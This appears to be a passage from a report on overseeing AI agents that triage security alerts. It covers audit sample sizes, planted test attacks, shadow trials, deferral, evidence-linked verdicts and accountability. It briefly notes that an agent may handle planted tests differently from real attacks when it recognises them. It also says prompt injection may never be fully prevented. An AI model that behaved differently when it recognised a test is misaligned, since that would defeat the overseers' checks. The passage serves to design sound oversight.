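The evidence for this consists mostly of practitioners' expectations. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared it to the decline of map reading, and predicted a generation of staff who could not work without language models. Others said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while some thought juniors benefit most from its help. A centre that gives agents mainly to its juniors would therefore rely on the people least able to spot errors to check the agents' work. In *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting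 Processes* (2024), a team leader likewise did not want automation to become a crutch for hunters.

A security chief whose company uses a language model to train new staff said they now learn the job much faster, and an engineer said senior colleagues had more time because juniors put their questions to a tool. But faster training doesn't necessarily mean deeper knowledge. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on other office work in which fluent AI assistance made people feel they understood a great deal when they had learned least.

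Dependence can develop quickly even among experienced staff. Near the end of the university study, which gave analysts the Companion for about four months, one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The remark shows a change of habit but doesn't prove a loss of skill. To measure skill, a centre could have juniors triage a small sample of alerts without AI every week and compare their results over time. This would also keep them in practice and give the centre human verdicts that the agent had not influenced.

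### How many closed alerts must people check?

If 4 of every 10,000 closures are missed attacks, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0004)ⁿ

The chance reaches 95 per cent at about 7,500 checks. At ten minutes each, those checks would take a single reviewer 1,250 hours, or 156 eight-hour days. In that time, the agent would close about 625 real alerts.

This formula fits checks spread over many days. Reviewers would have to check about 5,300 of a single day's 10,000 closures to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 4 missed attacks. The 5,300 and 7,500 figures both assume that reviewers recognise every missed attack they check. If they recognised only 80 per cent, the 7,500 checks would rise to about 9,400.

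Even a large audit that finds no missed attacks gives limited reassurance. If 7,500 checks found none, the centre could be 95 per cent confident that missed attacks made up less than about 0.04 per cent of closures. But 0.04 per cent of 10,000 daily closures is 4, so the agent could still be missing almost 4 of every 10 attacks.

Small audits are much better at finding faulty investigations. If 5 per cent of closures relied on a search of the wrong period, 48 random checks would have about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one. Reviewers should therefore record whether the investigation was sound as well as whether the verdict was right. They should also reach their own verdict before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, though Singh and colleagues note that delaying an AI's answer can lead people to rely on it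 too little. In an audit, relying on it too little only adds some time.

Random audits can't detect an attack if the logs that would reveal it have expired, or if the reviewer also judges it harmless. They miss alerts that a suppression rule removed before the agent saw them, unless the centre samples those separately.

### Choosing which closures to check

Reviewers can find missed attacks faster if they check riskier closures more often. Riskier closures might include alerts on administrators' accounts, alerts closed after an empty search, and benign verdicts that depend on text an outsider could have written. Suppose a tenth of all closures are in this riskier group and contain 3 of the day's 4 missed attacks. Reviewers would need about 1,000 checks within the group for a 95 per cent chance of finding a missed attack, compared with 7,500 checks across all closures.

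The saving from auditing only one group of dismissals depends on how well that group predicts errors, and empty searches predict them only moderately. Across the five methods in ALERT-BENCH, about 18 per cent of dismissals made without finding any records were wrong, compared with about 11 per cent of all dismissals. A centre that audited only empty searches would also miss the many wrong dismissals that came after a search had found something.

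Some checks should therefore remain random. A reviewer with 48 checks a day might spend 40 on the 1,000 riskier closures and 8 on the other 9,000. Each missed attack found in the first group would represent about 25 in that group, while one found in the second would represent about 1,125. The centre could use these weights to estimate the total missed attacks, although a single discovery in the second group would make the estimate very uncertain.

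### Planting test attacks

A centre can also stage harmless imitations of attacks and check whether the agent escalates them. If it runs 60 independent tests, an agent with a true miss rate of *m* has a (1 − *m*)⁶⁰ chance of catching them all. That chance is 5 per cent when *m* is 4.9 per cent, so if the agent misses none, the centre can be 95 per cent confident that the agent's miss rate on attacks of that kind is below about 5 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, the centre would need about 300 tests without a miss.

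Testing an agent with planted attacks takes far fewer checks than a random audit, because every planted attack tests recall, while nearly every alert in a random sample is harmless. If ten attacks were planted independently, an agent with a miss rate of 40.4 per cent would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of catching all ten. Even a small centre could therefore find out that an agent was as poor as Direct-Prompt before letting it close alerts.

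The result applies only to attacks like those tested, which limits it severely. Testing the agent with sixty website scans doesn't show how it handles a stolen password, and if the scans are nearly identical, they may amount to little more than one test. Staff can imitate only the attacks they think of, which tend to be noisy and well documented. The agent may also handle a test differently from a real attack if the machine's name or the timing shows that it is a test.

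The centre should create the test activity on a real machine so that it passes through the same detection rules, suppression rules and fixed queries as an intrusion would. An alert placed directly in the agent's queue would test only the agent. Somebody outside the triage team needs a list of the tests, so that analysts don't isolate a machine unnecessarily. That person must also remove the closed test cases from the agent's precedents, or a missed test could teach it to miss the next real attack. The centre must repeat the tests after each change to the model, its instructions or the log format.

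### Running the agent beside human analysts

In a trial run, the agent investigates alerts and records its verdicts, but only the analysts' decisions take effect. If the analysts can't see the agent's verdicts, the centre can count how often the agent would have closed an attack that they caught. In the running example, the analysts catch 8 attack alerts a day, so the centre would have 60 confirmed attack alerts in about eight days. The only extra work would be comparing the records.

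A trial of a few weeks would be too short for most centres to measure an agent's miss rate. NCSA, for example, had only 11 successful attacks in more than four years. A trial also can't reveal attacks that both the analysts and the agent miss. It is more useful for finding out how many harmless alerts the agent would escalate and which local facts it lacks.

Planted attacks can supply the real positives that a short trial lacks. After the trial, the centre might let the agent close alerts from one detection rule at a time, as Elastic advises, starting with rules on which the agent has caught varied test attacks. Many centres may already have gone further. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of respondents to a Dropzone AI survey use AI in full production. Dropzone sells such agents, and the article doesn't report how many of these centres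 tested them first.

### When should the agent defer?

An agent can leave a case to a person when it lacks the evidence to decide. *LLMs in the Security Operations Center* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, argues against closing every alert above one fixed confidence score. It suggests having the model list possible explanations and the evidence that would distinguish them, and leaving the choice to an analyst. For the finance clerk's laptop, the agent might list a changed template, a new employee's script and an intruder as possible explanations, and note that comparing the document with the stored template would settle much of the question.

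Deferring every unclear alert would take too much of analysts' time. In ALERT-BENCH, the five methods dismissed about 18 per cent of harmless alerts without finding any records. If an agent in the running example sent all such alerts to analysts, they would receive about 1,830 extra harmless alerts a day. At ten minutes per alert, these would take 38 shifts to check. The analysts would also receive about 2 of the 10 real alerts. The agent should try another search first, as AIDA's Judge can require, and defer only if that also fails. Even so, many of Thurner and colleagues' participants wanted language models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person.

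Engineers can also use deferred cases to learn what knowledge to write down. The Companion could have settled its 15 uncertain tunnelling alerts if somebody had recorded that students often use the tunnelling service. The record should be limited to students, though, because an intruder might use the same service on a finance server.

### Verdicts linked to evidence

Reviewers can work faster if each claim in a verdict points to the record behind it. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts distrusted the Companion's written accounts of its lookups, even when the accounts were correct. Use rose sharply after the software began attaching screenshots of the original pages, and analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90 per cent of tickets. The exact effect of the change is uncertain because only three tickets preceded it. But analysts could check the screenshots instead of repeating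 the lookup, because ordinary software captured the images and the model could not alter them.

A persuasive explanation without such evidence can do harm. A participant in Thurner and colleagues' study observed that language models can give plausible reasons for wrong answers. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance. It also cites research in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was much easier than doing the task alone.

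Short explanations are easier to read, but they may omit what the reviewer needs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, train models to justify each verdict in three to five one-sentence points. They choose training examples by keeping the steps that most affect a model's answer. They report 94.2 per cent accuracy in grading risk, but this doesn't show that people can catch the wrong answers. A step the model never took has no effect on its answer, so it would not appear among the points.

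Screenshots have the same limit. A genuine screenshot of a clean reputation check proves that the agent looked up the address, but not that the check was informative or that the agent ran the other searches it needed. The list of unchecked points suggested earlier for hand-offs between agents would therefore help human reviewers too.

### Which actions can people undo?

SecureWorld recommends deciding what to automate by asking how hard a wrong action would be to undo. This test works well when a wrong action disconnects a laptop for an hour. One participant in Thurner and colleagues' study argued similarly that an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day, while a late response may let an attack succeed. Another participant considered automated actions too risky. Both can be right, depending on what the action interrupts.

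SecureWorld also classes alert triage as reversible. An analyst can reopen a closed alert with one click, but only after learning that the closure was wrong, and nobody can undo any data theft that happened before then.

Software could automatically reopen closed alerts when related evidence appears. In the earlier example, the administrator's sign-in from the finance clerk's laptop came two days after the first alert. If the sign-in had reopened that alert, an analyst would have seen both together. This would not help with an intruder who set off only one alert, and activity on a busy server might cause old cases to reopen every hour.

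### Official guidance and accountability

Official guidance generally favours human oversight without requiring a person to approve every action. The US standards institute NIST published its current incident-response guide, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, in April 2025. Zhao and colleagues cite it for the claim that triage systems "must maintain auditability", but its recommendations are not binding. The guide follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose examples include both automatic containment by security software and manual containment by responders. The framework also suggests regular manual reviews of logs from technologies that automation can't monitor well enough.

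CISA advised against replacing human responders with SOAR. Later, in December 2025, CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other agencies advised operators of industrial systems to keep people in the loop when they use AI and to build in failsafes. The NCSC also warned that month that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and advised them to limit what a manipulated model can do. This advice supports restricting an agent's permissions, but it doesn't cover how many closed alerts a centre should audit.

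Practitioners disagree about how far automation should go. Most of those Thurner and colleagues interviewed preferred an assistant to an autonomous system, and one engineer said an analyst should review every assessment. The security chiefs they interviewed considered automation essential because of the number of alerts, and one had already deployed a language model to handle part of the response to suspicious logins. Fuchs goes further and asks whether centres that refuse AI can survive. The engineer was thinking of a single wrong assessment, while the security chiefs were thinking of more alerts than staff could read.

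Analysts can become more wary of automation after using it. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022), analysts named automation as the feature they most wanted before they tried the tools, but afterwards several worried about too much of it, and one asked for a double check in case of errors. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025), Tilbury and Flowerday surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated. If that preference is widespread, arrangements that ask analysts to approve an agent's work all day may be unpopular as well as ineffective.

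When analysts share work with an AI, it is also harder to say who is responsible for a mistake. One security chief asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would answer for a model's error, and added that a customer hit by ransomware would want accountability. Others said that analysts feel less personally responsible when they share a decision with an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with accountability, so unclear responsibility may make errors more likely.

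Blaming an analyst who had 2.9 seconds to approve a wrong closure would be unreasonable. The manager who enabled automatic closing had more control over the outcome, because they chose the threshold, the tests and the number of audits. A centre's charter could state who may enable automatic closing for each detection rule, and require that person to keep the test results and turn off automatic closing if the agent starts missing planted attacks.
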